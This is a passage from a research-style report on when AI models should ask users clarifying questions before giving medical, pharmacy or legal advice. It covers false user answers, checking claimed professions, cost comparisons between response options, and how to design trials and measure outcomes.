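Accorsi and colleagues found that 66% of runs that ended in a referral to an emergency department were followed by another run in the same session, compared with only 9% of runs that ended in a video appointment. (The paper describes these as shares of users, but its denominators are numbers of runs.) About 9% of users ever went back a screen to reconsider a reply, so most of those who wanted a different result apparently started over instead of changing an answer.

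The gap between 66% and 9% would fit with people trying to avoid the emergency department, but the data don't show whether someone invented a milder complaint, had two real symptoms, or chose the wrong category at first. The app was also very cautious. It sent people to an emergency department in 59% of runs, so some users may have been right to doubt it. At most, the 66% shows how often people looked for another result, and the share who lied to get one must be lower.

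Other patients exaggerate to get care sooner. Archer and colleagues heard from practitioners that some patients overstated their symptoms, and one patient admitted having to "kind of bend" the online form to get an appointment. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* describes patients who had learned which complaints would move them up the queue. Doctors usually noticed the mismatch, but found it easier to treat these patients than to argue. Neither study reports how often patients exaggerate.

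Exaggeration can also hurt patients who tell the truth. *Choreographing Triage*, a 2026 study based on observing three NHS practices, found that patients learned wording that signalled urgency and that doctors learned to discount it. One doctor interpreted a graphic message about vomiting blood as "testing the boundaries" to see whether anyone would ring back. The same assumption could be fatal for a patient who really is vomiting blood.

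An assistant that only gives advice can deal with possibly false answers by trusting some replies more than others. It should accept a report of a red flag at face value, because an unnecessary warning usually does much less harm than a missed emergency. It should be more careful with a reply that would make its advice less cautious, particularly if the user has just seen a result they didn't like.

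### Claims about profession or purpose

Users sometimes say who they are or why they want to know something, and a claim such as "I'm a nurse" may be true and relevant. A pharmacist who receives an odd request can look at the customer, ring the surgery or check a professional register, but an assistant in an ordinary chat usually can't do any of this because it has only the user's words. Extra detail doesn't help if the assistant can't check that either.

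The value of the claim as evidence also depends on what it gets the user. Suppose that a share *n* of the people asking a question are nurses, that a share *t* of the nurses say so, and that a share *l* of everyone else falsely claims to be a nurse. Then

share of claims that are true = *nt* ÷ (*nt* + (1 − *n*)*l*)

In an invented example, 10% of the people asking are nurses, 80% of the nurses say so, and 5% of the others falsely claim to be nurses, so 64% of the claims are true. Suppose people then discover that the claim gets them a fuller answer, and the share who lie rises to 40%. Only 18% of the claims are now true, although the nurses behave as before. A developer therefore can't judge a claim's reliability from a period when the claim didn't affect the answer.

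A claim about purpose is weaker still, because no one can check a person's intentions against a register. This helps justify the OpenAI rule described earlier, which bans asking about intentions before deciding whether to refuse.

In Anthropic's general principles, Askell and Carlsmith say they want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which is a reason not to interrogate a user who says she is a nurse. But they also see a place for firm rules where flexibility would invite manipulation.

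An assistant can reconcile these aims by asking who would be hurt if the claim were false. If a self-described nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, the assistant can give it with the usual warnings. The claim hardly matters because the figure is printed on the packet. If a false claim could seriously hurt somebody else, the assistant should give only an answer that would be acceptable even if many of the people making the claim were lying.

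Developers can sometimes verify a user's profession outside the conversation. For example, a hospital can restrict an assistant to staff accounts and state in the model's instructions that every user is a clinician. The hospital is then responsible for the check, and the model doesn't have to infer the user's profession from the wording of a message.

### Asking without revealing the cut-off

An assistant can ask "How old is your child, in months?" instead of "Is your child at least two?", which hints at the reply the parent needs to give. Similarly, a pharmacy can ask for height and weight and calculate the BMI itself, rather than ask whether the customer's BMI is high enough. This takes almost no extra effort and also prevents honest mistakes by users who would have miscalculated.

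A determined user can still give false answers to get the result they want. Many medical cut-offs are public, and a user who gets an unwelcome result can start a new conversation and reply differently, as users of the Brazilian app could.

A developer can also make a successful lie less dangerous. In the first section's example, a parent's lie about a 22-month-old's age also raised the dose. If the assistant calculates the dose from weight and uses age only to decide whether to refer the parent to a doctor, the lie no longer changes the dose. The parent still avoids the referral by lying about age, but has no reason to lie about weight.

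### Cross-checking replies

The assistant can compare a reply with what the user said earlier. If a parent mentions a 22-month-old and later says that the child is two, the assistant can ask, "You mentioned 22 months earlier. Which is right?" This wording allows for the possibility that the parent rounded the age and doesn't accuse them of lying.

Online pharmacies can also look for patterns across orders. The General Pharmaceutical Council expects their systems to flag several orders to one address, one person using several accounts, and different names with the same payment details. Families or flatmates could trigger some of these flags innocently, so staff have to examine them. An assistant would need to store and link conversations to do anything similar. That could make honest users withhold more information, and it is hard to justify for a question about a dose of children's ibuprofen.

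Within a single session, software can at least keep a red flag when the user restarts the questions. In the Brazilian app, a doctor provided a later check. Of the runs that led to a video appointment, 13.7% ended with the doctor sending the patient to an emergency department. Accorsi and colleagues don't report how many of these patients the app had already advised to go to one.

### Requiring proof

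Outside proof is the only one of these methods that can replace the user's word, but it makes work for several people. The customer has to find a record or attend a video call, the prescriber has to check the evidence, and a GP may have to answer an enquiry about someone else's prescription. Pulse's *Online weight-loss prescribers issued new rules that could increase GP workload* warned of the extra work for GPs when the British rules came out. GPs have also raised concerns about confidentiality, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPs raise confidentiality and safety concerns about online prescribing of weight-loss drugs*.

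The earlier formula, applied here to invented values, can show when requiring proof might be worthwhile. Suppose that the missing fact makes the default answer harmful for 5% of users, and that 70% of those users would lie at a gate. A simple gate places a burden of 0.5 on each user and drives away 20%. Requiring proof raises the burden to 2 and drives away 40%, but only 2% of the affected users get past it. The loss to each person who leaves is still 8. For the conditional answer, assume that the 70% who would lie at a gate also ignore the written condition.

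| Response | Average cost if the harm is 100 | Average cost if the harm is 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer immediately | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Ask, and believe the reply | 4.9 | 30.1 |
| Require proof | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Give a conditional answer | 3.7 | 35.2 |

When the potential harm is smaller, a conditional answer is best. Withholding the answer until the user supplies the missing information is barely better than answering immediately, because so many people lie, and requiring proof is worse than both. When the potential harm is larger, requiring proof is much better than any other option.

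However, this assumes that people who leave don't get the same thing from a less careful source. If the loss to each of them rises tenfold along with the harm, the total loss is nearly the same whether the assistant requires proof (34.6) or gives the conditional answer (35.2). Requiring proof therefore works best when every supplier does it, as the British regulator's rules aim to ensure. If only one assistant demands proof before giving facts that any search engine provides, it will mostly lead people to use a search engine instead.

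### Dropping the gate

Some questions aren't worth asking because too many of the people they are meant to stop will lie. The developer can remove such a question and have the assistant give everyone the safest answer that is still useful. In the table, this was the best choice for the smaller harm, even though most affected users ignored the condition.

Limits can reduce harm without depending on anyone's honesty. In 2010, Ireland issued guidance telling pharmacists to supervise codeine sales and supply no more than three days' worth before a medical review, so a customer who lied to a pharmacist would get three days' supply rather than a month's. *A mixed-methods systematic review of the prevalence, reasons, associated harms* reports that poisonings involving codeine products fell 62% afterwards. The limit may not explain the whole reduction, because supervision was introduced at the same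 time and other things may have changed too.

An assistant can't ration information in quite this way, but it can give an amount for one dose, state the daily maximum and say when to see a doctor. The drawback is that users with unusual needs get a more cautious answer than they would if the assistant could believe them.

### Are hidden criteria unfair?

Hiding the purpose of a question makes honest errors more likely, because a user who doesn't know how the assistant uses a reply can't tell when the assistant has made a mistake. Suppose someone answers "no" to a question about kidney disease because their doctor only ever called it "reduced kidney function". They might have mentioned the condition if the assistant had said it was checking whether ibuprofen was safe for their kidneys.

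Secrecy can also encourage the false answers it is meant to prevent, because people who think a process is arbitrary may feel justified in exaggerating. In *Choreographing Triage*, patients who found the system opaque improvised ways around it. One described a form on which somebody at the other end "tells you whether you're worth it".

But telling users exactly which reply leads to which result makes lying easier. A reasonable compromise is to explain why the assistant is asking a question without saying what result each reply leads to: "I'm asking your child's age because very young children can need a doctor's advice before taking this." The developer can publish the full rules elsewhere so that anyone can challenge a result. Some people will read the rules to cheat, but they could already do that with a widely published medical cut-off.

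This compromise is harder to defend if a user loses access to something important. The assistant should then say which fact led to the result and let the user correct it. A correction that makes the advice less cautious may need a check, but the user should at least know that they can correct the fact.

### Honest users without proof

Requiring proof excludes some people who are telling the truth. They may have no regular doctor or no camera, or they may not want a pharmacy to contact their GP. The people most likely to be excluded may also have the most trouble getting care elsewhere.

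The General Pharmaceutical Council's rules partly address this problem. A prescriber can choose between several kinds of evidence, so a customer without a camera can still be weighed in person. If someone has no regular prescriber or won't agree to share information, the prescriber can assess the individual risk and must record why they did or didn't prescribe. A customer who is turned down should be directed to a service that can assess them.

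An assistant can use the same features. It should accept more than one form of proof, let the user talk to a person, and give everyone the advice that doesn't depend on the unverified fact. Someone who can't prove their weight can still learn what the medicine does, which side effects need urgent attention and where to have their weight checked. If the user reports a warning sign of an emergency, the assistant should give the emergency advice immediately, without asking for proof.

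## Measuring whether asking first improves outcomes

A developer can choose the right questions, word them well and guard against false replies without ever finding out whether users end up better off. The most informative measures of outcomes are also the hardest to collect. For example, the parent of the feverish toddler needs the child to get a suitable dose. A developer can easily count how often the assistant asks about the bottle, but that count is weak evidence of whether the dose was suitable.

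### Measures from weakest to strongest

| Measure | For the ibuprofen request | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of asking | How often the assistant asks anything | A question about flavour counts |
| Precision and recall of asking | Whether it asks for the strength, and how many of its questions are needless | The parent may not reply |
| Share of essential facts obtained | Whether it knows the strength before it answers | It may misuse the fact |
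| Answer quality | Whether the volume suits the bottle and the child | A guess can be right, and the parent may ignore the answer |
| User satisfaction | How the parent rates the assistant | The parent can't tell a right dose from a wrong one |
| What users then do | How much the parent pours | Parents may misreport it |
| What happens to them | Whether the child recovers or comes to harm | Serious harm is rare, and most fevers pass anyway |

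Satisfaction is hard to place in this order because users report it themselves but may not know whether the advice was good. A parent who has unknowingly given a double dose may still be very satisfied. Similarly, the favourable ratings in Google's Wayfinding studies couldn't show whether the chatbot's advice had become more accurate.

A developer should score the third measure as all or nothing, because a model that knows the weight but not the strength still can't work out the dose. Huang and colleagues call this "final sufficiency" in their MT-InfoSeek benchmark. A model meets it when it has gathered enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it then gives. They also record how often a model keeps asking after it has enough information.

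The weaker measures help locate faults. If parents still pour the wrong amount, the developer can work back up the table to see whether the assistant miscalculated, the parent didn't reply, or the assistant never asked about the bottle.

### Why accuracy overstates good questioning

An assistant can answer correctly without asking for the fact the answer depends on. MediQ, the medical benchmark mentioned earlier, lets a model question a patient before it picks an answer. Huang and colleagues instead gave a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters only the incomplete description at the start of each case and made it choose from the listed answers without asking questions. They then repeated the test with all the facts.

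| Set of cases | Right with incomplete facts | Right with all the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT-MD | 69% | 91% |
| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% |

The model chose the right diagnosis in roughly 60% to 70% of cases from the incomplete facts alone. Someone who saw only that score might think the model had taken a passable patient history, although it had taken none. The listed answers presumably helped, since a model can pick the most common diagnosis that fits the opening description.

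A developer can allow for this by testing the same model with and without the missing facts, then calculating how much of the gap its questions close:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy after asking − accuracy without the facts) ÷ (accuracy with all the facts − accuracy without them)

Suppose the Qwen model scored 72% (an invented figure) on the MedQA test set after questioning the patient. It would have closed half of the gap, because (72 − 58) ÷ (86 − 58) = 0.5.

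Accuracy is even more misleading when one value of the missing fact is much more common than the others. In the earlier dosing example, 5% of parents had infant drops, so an assistant that always answers "5 mL" is right about the bottle 95% of the time, and each of its mistakes is a double dose. If the test includes equal numbers of the two bottles, the same assistant is right only half the time. The balanced test is better for detecting guesses, but to predict errors among real parents, the developer has to weight its results by how common each bottle is.

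### Clarifying questions can make users less careful

In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues published an experiment on how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions, such as planning a night in New York or buying a smart lock. The assistant asked half the participants two questions before answering and answered the other half immediately.

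Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the scenario left open. In the smart lock scenario, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could prefer to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. Its answers followed the stated preferences, and where it hadn't asked, the software picked an option at random.

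Each participant received one correct answer and two faulty ones. Each faulty answer broke one requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen. They either accepted the answer or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
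| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which the participant pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

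All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for pointing out faults. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

Participants who had answered the assistant's questions were more likely to accept a faulty answer if the fault concerned a topic the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of these answers unchanged, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. They pointed out 23% of the faults in topics the questions had covered and 37% of the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes a topic feel settled. For example, a participant who has chosen to install the lock and sees an answer that respects that choice may not check the delivery date again.

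But the text also differed. A part the assistant had asked about matched the participant's stated preference, while the other part followed a random choice, so the participant may have looked at it more closely. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The increase from 39% to 52% in acceptance of faulty answers probably overstates how much the questions made people less attentive. Acceptance of correct answers rose by about as much, so participants became more willing to accept any answer but no worse at telling good answers from bad. Some of the increase was reasonable, because people who hadn't answered questions received answers based on randomly chosen preferences. They asked for changes to suit their taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for people who had answered questions. Someone who asked for a different hotel without noticing the fault still counted as not accepting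 the faulty answer.

The larger limitation is that the researchers wrote the answers in advance and planted the errors. Both groups received two faulty answers out of three, so the experiment doesn't test whether questions make answers better, which is the main reason for asking them. The questions were also about preferences, whereas a gate's questions are about facts that can make an answer wrong. And participants had nothing at stake, since none of them would have to use the lock.

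If users accept 39% of faulty answers when the assistant asks no questions and 52% when it does, as the results suggest, asking reduces the number of faults users act on only if it cuts the share of faulty answers by more than a quarter. Asking about the bottle could easily cut doses based on the wrong strength by that much. It wouldn't prevent an unrelated mistake, such as the wrong interval between doses, and the parent might be less likely to catch that mistake after being asked questions. Zheng and colleagues recommend that software run extra checks on the parts of an answer that the questions covered. A dosing assistant could also use ordinary code to calculate the volume and look up the interval.

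Users can't be expected to find every kind of mistake, even when the assistant asks no questions. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified the broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that had to be checked against the sources.

Unlike *Is That Clear?*, the picture experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues showed that better questions can improve the result. But both of its assistants asked questions, so it can't show whether asking is better than not asking.

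### What people do with the advice

Studies of AI advice seldom follow people after the conversation ends. One exception is a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and researchers contacted them again two to three weeks later. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

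All participants first filled in a questionnaire about themselves, but only some versions of the chatbot received the answers. This design separates the benefit of using personal information from the effect of asking for it, which *Is That Clear?* couldn't do. When the chatbot had the information, 77.7% of participants said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Participants whose chatbot had the information also reported higher well-being.

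However, people who received advice were no better off in the long run than those who had chatted about hobbies. A developer who measured only whether people followed the advice would have considered it a success. Well-being is a broad outcome to expect a single conversation to change, so a trial of a gate should also measure a narrower one, such as whether the tenant met the deadline.

The follow-up also shows a weakness of self-reports. In the hobbies group, 59.5% of people said they had followed advice from the chatbot, although nobody had instructed it to give any. Without that group for comparison, the other groups' figures would look more impressive than they are.

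Comparing the same users before and after a change is a poor substitute for a control group. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because of repeated use, whether or not it had personal information about them. If a developer introduced a rule on Monday that an assistant must get missing information before answering, and surveyed users on Friday, they could easily credit the rule with changes caused by repeated use.

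### Designing a trial

Suppose American tenants ask an assistant how long they have to contest an eviction, and it currently guesses the state from the user's location and assumes the most common kind of court document. A developer who wants to replace these guesses with a gate could randomly assign users to three groups, called *arms*.

| Arm | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- |
| Plain answer | Gives a deadline based on its guesses, without mentioning them |
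| Conditional answer | States the guesses, then gives the deadline |
| Gate | Asks for the state, the document and the date it arrived, then gives the deadline |

In all three arms, the assistant begins with the advice for tenants who have a hearing today or who expect officers to remove them.

The conditional arm is necessary because, as in the earlier cost comparison, a gate can do better than a plain answer but worse than a conditional one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that a model trained to list a request's possible meanings and answer each one did better than every version tested that asked the user to choose. The result may not apply to requests with missing facts, since the requests tested were ambiguous, but it is a good reason to include the conditional arm.

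A developer shouldn't give users the plain answer for the sake of a trial if it already has strong evidence that the answer is dangerous, as with infant drops. It can instead compare only the gate with the conditional answer, or ask volunteers to measure out a dose that no child will take.

The software should assign each tenant to an arm after it detects that a fact is missing and before it asks anything. If the developer instead compared tenants who completed the questions with all tenants who got a plain answer, the first group would include only those patient enough to finish. Detection has to work the same way in all three arms, so that each contains only requests the gate would have stopped. If a fifth of requests lack a fact and the developer analyses every request, the average effect shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the trial needs about five times as many requests.

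The experiment should also assign versions of the assistant by user. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this when they tested a new customer support assistant at Airbnb. If the software assigned each conversation separately, a tenant who closed a chat that withheld the answer and started again might get the answer without supplying the missing information.

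The developer then has to count everyone it assigned, including those who left at the first question. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) took this approach in a trial of a well-being app, analysing all participants however little they used it. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) does the same in a trial of a sales chatbot on 100 websites. Its main outcome is revenue per randomised visitor after refunds, so people who never message the chatbot still count. The share of visitors who send a message is only a descriptive figure, since a chatbot can start many conversations without helping anyone.

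Some researchers exclude people who leave and check that each arm lost a similar share. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with a voice chatbot, 21.3% of the 870 people who passed the first attention check didn't finish, and dropout didn't differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.064). Comparing dropout rates can't justify excluding dropouts from a trial of a gate, because the developer expects the gate to make people leave. Even equal rates wouldn't be enough if hurried people left one arm and confused people left another.

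Because of good abandonment, the developer can't count everyone who leaves as a failure. In Microsoft's study of search sessions, trained judges rated 53.2% of searches that ended without a click as successful and 6.5% of those with a click as failures. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* states that the sample contained extra difficult sessions, so these aren't rates for ordinary searches. The developer can only find out what happened to tenants who leave by contacting them, so it has to get permission and contact details from everyone before assignment. Some people will refuse, but equally in every arm.

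Behavioural data can supplement the follow-up but not replace it. Microsoft's researchers don't use their measure of success when a change to the page affects the signals it depends on, such as scrolling. A gate creates the same problem by adding messages to every conversation, so longer conversations aren't a sign of interest. The researchers also check that the number of users in each arm matches the planned split. If a planned equal split produces 2,250 users in one arm and 1,950 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the software may be losing users before it records them.

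The developer should report urgent cases separately. Suppose 2% of tenants have a hearing that day, which is 45 people in an arm of 2,250. If the gate caused five of them to miss the hearing, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, and a modest gain for everyone else would hide the drop. The published results should include the number of urgent cases in each arm, how long each person waited for the urgent advice, and what happened next. Even if none of the 45 came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 6%, so the trial can't prove that the gate is safe for them.

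### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a trial has 1,000 tenants in each arm, and that a tenant does well if they take the right step before the deadline. When the assistant answers immediately, 70% do well. When it requires answers to its questions first, 25% leave when they see the questions, and 85% of those who stay do well.

The gate arm includes the 250 tenants who left without completing the questions. Counting only those who completed them gives 85% against 70%, an apparent gain of 15 percentage points.

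success with the gate = 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × (share of leavers who do well elsewhere)

| Leavers who do well elsewhere | Success in the whole gate arm | Difference from the plain answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.75% | −6.25 points |
| 20% | 68.75% | −1.25 points |
| 25% | 70% | None |
| 40% | 73.75% | +3.75 points |
| 85% | 85% | +15 points |

The 15-point gain is correct only if people who leave do as well as people who stay. If 40% of those who leave do well elsewhere, perhaps by calling a legal aid office, the true gain is 3.75 points. If only 20% do, the gate makes outcomes worse.

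Part of the apparent gain may also arise because the tenants who stay would have done better anyway. If 80% of the 750 patient tenants and 40% of the 250 others would have done well with a plain answer, that would match the 70% in the plain arm. The gate would then help the patient tenants by 5 points, not 15. If the others do as well elsewhere as they would have with a plain answer, the overall gain is again 3.75 points.

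The developer can't detect so small a gain with 1,000 people per arm. For a standard trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For 70% and 73.75%, n is about 2,250. With 1,000 per arm, the chance of detecting the gain is a little under half. To detect the harm in the 20% row, the developer would need about 21,000 people per arm. A trial planned around the 15-point gain, on the other hand, would have fewer than 120 people per arm and would probably find nothing.

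Airbnb had a similar experience in an early stage of its test, with about 1,300 users per arm. The new assistant offered a human agent in 2.5% of replies, compared with 9.6% for the old one. The share of users who solved their problem without an agent rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12, so a sample large enough to measure the change in the assistant's behaviour was too small to establish whether customers benefited.

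Adding a trial arm that receives the conditional answer can change the decision. If 76% of tenants in that arm do well, the gate beats the plain answer by 3.75 percentage points but trails the conditional answer by 2.25, so it is the wrong choice. Confirming that 2.25-point difference would take about 5,800 people per arm. A developer who can't recruit that many should report the range of plausible differences, and may reasonably prefer the conditional answer because it delays nobody.

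Missing follow-up data widens the range further. Suppose the developer knows the outcome for every tenant who stayed but can reach only 150 of the 250 who left, and 60 of those 150 did well. The gate could then be anywhere from 0.25 points worse than the plain answer, if none of the other 100 did well, to 9.75 points better, if all of them did. The tenants who couldn't be reached may differ from those who could, because someone who has just lost their home may also have stopped answering messages.

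### Replaying logged requests

A trial is slow and exposes real people to mistakes, so the developer should first find out offline whether the missing fact changes the answer. Past conversations are useful because users often supply the fact after seeing a poor answer. The developer runs the assistant on the original request with and without that fact, several times each because a model's answers vary. Before doing this, the developer should remove names and exclude users who haven't agreed to such use of their data.

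Scorers have to judge both versions against the complete request, as Wen and colleagues did with their research agents. A scorer who sees only the shortened question doesn't know where the tenant lives, and so may give high marks to an answer about the wrong state.

In a hypothetical replay of 400 eviction requests, restoring the tenant's state changes the deadline in 60 of them, while restoring the reason for the missed rent changes it in 2. The state is worth considering for a gate, but the reason isn't, unless giving the original deadline would have been disastrous in those 2 cases. The 60 cases also provide a first estimate of *p*, the chance that the missing fact makes the default answer harmful, although a person has to check how many of the original deadlines would have hurt someone.

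This estimate is biased because tenants who never noticed that the answer was about another state had no reason to correct it, so their conversations look like successes in the log. The developer can partly make up for this by removing the fact from complete requests, as in the tests described earlier, but the shortened requests must read like something a person would write. When Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to tell their shortened questions from the researchers' own first attempts, it was right 58% and 54% of the time in two rounds, close to guessing. People also checked every shortened question and corrected some.

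Developers can also test the decision to ask by replaying it with and without the question. *CLEAT* uses this comparison for training. The comparison requires a simulated user to answer the question.

To compare the old and new assistants without risk to customers, Zhao and colleagues replayed real Airbnb requests through both, while customers saw only the old one's replies. In the replay, the new assistant offered a human agent less often, and the same drop appeared in a later test with users. But a replay can't show how customers would have reacted to the new assistant, or which of them would have left. The next message in a logged conversation responds to what the old assistant wrote, so if the new one asks a question, the log contains no reply to it.

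The developer should set the pass marks before looking at the results. Airbnb's requirements included at least 90% correct replies and no more than 1% bad ones. One version passed the checks on correctness and support from sources but failed a separate check on risk, so the company didn't release it to more users.

### Monitoring after launch

A required question that worked in the trial can stop working when the model, the law or the users change. For each question, the developer should record at least how many people saw it, how many answered, how many chose "I don't know", and how often the reply changed the assistant's answer. If nearly everyone gives the same reply, a conditional answer may now be enough. A sudden rise in "I don't know" may mean, for example, that a court has redesigned its forms.

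These figures can't show whether the gate still helps, because nobody is getting the conditional answer instead. One solution is to keep giving that answer to a small random group. Suppose 10,000 tenants a month send incomplete requests and 5% of them are in this group. After one month, the developer could reliably detect only a difference in success of about 6 percentage points or more. After six months, it could detect a difference of about 2.4 points. If evidence shows that one response is clearly more dangerous, the developer should stop giving it.

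Complaints are a poor guide to whether the gate is too strict, because people who leave seldom complain. The developer can offset this by contacting a random sample of people who left and having a lawyer read a random sample of completed conversations. The lawyer's review matters more if users who have answered questions are less likely to notice mistakes.

Airbnb introduced its assistant to a small share of users first, then expanded by region and language, keeping the old system ready as a fallback. Zhao and colleagues log each component separately so that staff can reverse a faulty change without withdrawing the whole assistant. They also compared risks by category. Among replies about cancellations and refunds, for example, reviewers' software flagged 8.4% from the new assistant and 7.6% from the old system, a difference that could be due to chance.

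There were too few cases on the rarest and most serious topics to estimate a reliable rate. Airbnb uses separate software, rather than the assistant's judgement, to detect messages about safety and send them to a person. A developer of a gated assistant can handle red flags the same way, and can review each case in which a user reported one and then left, without waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate.
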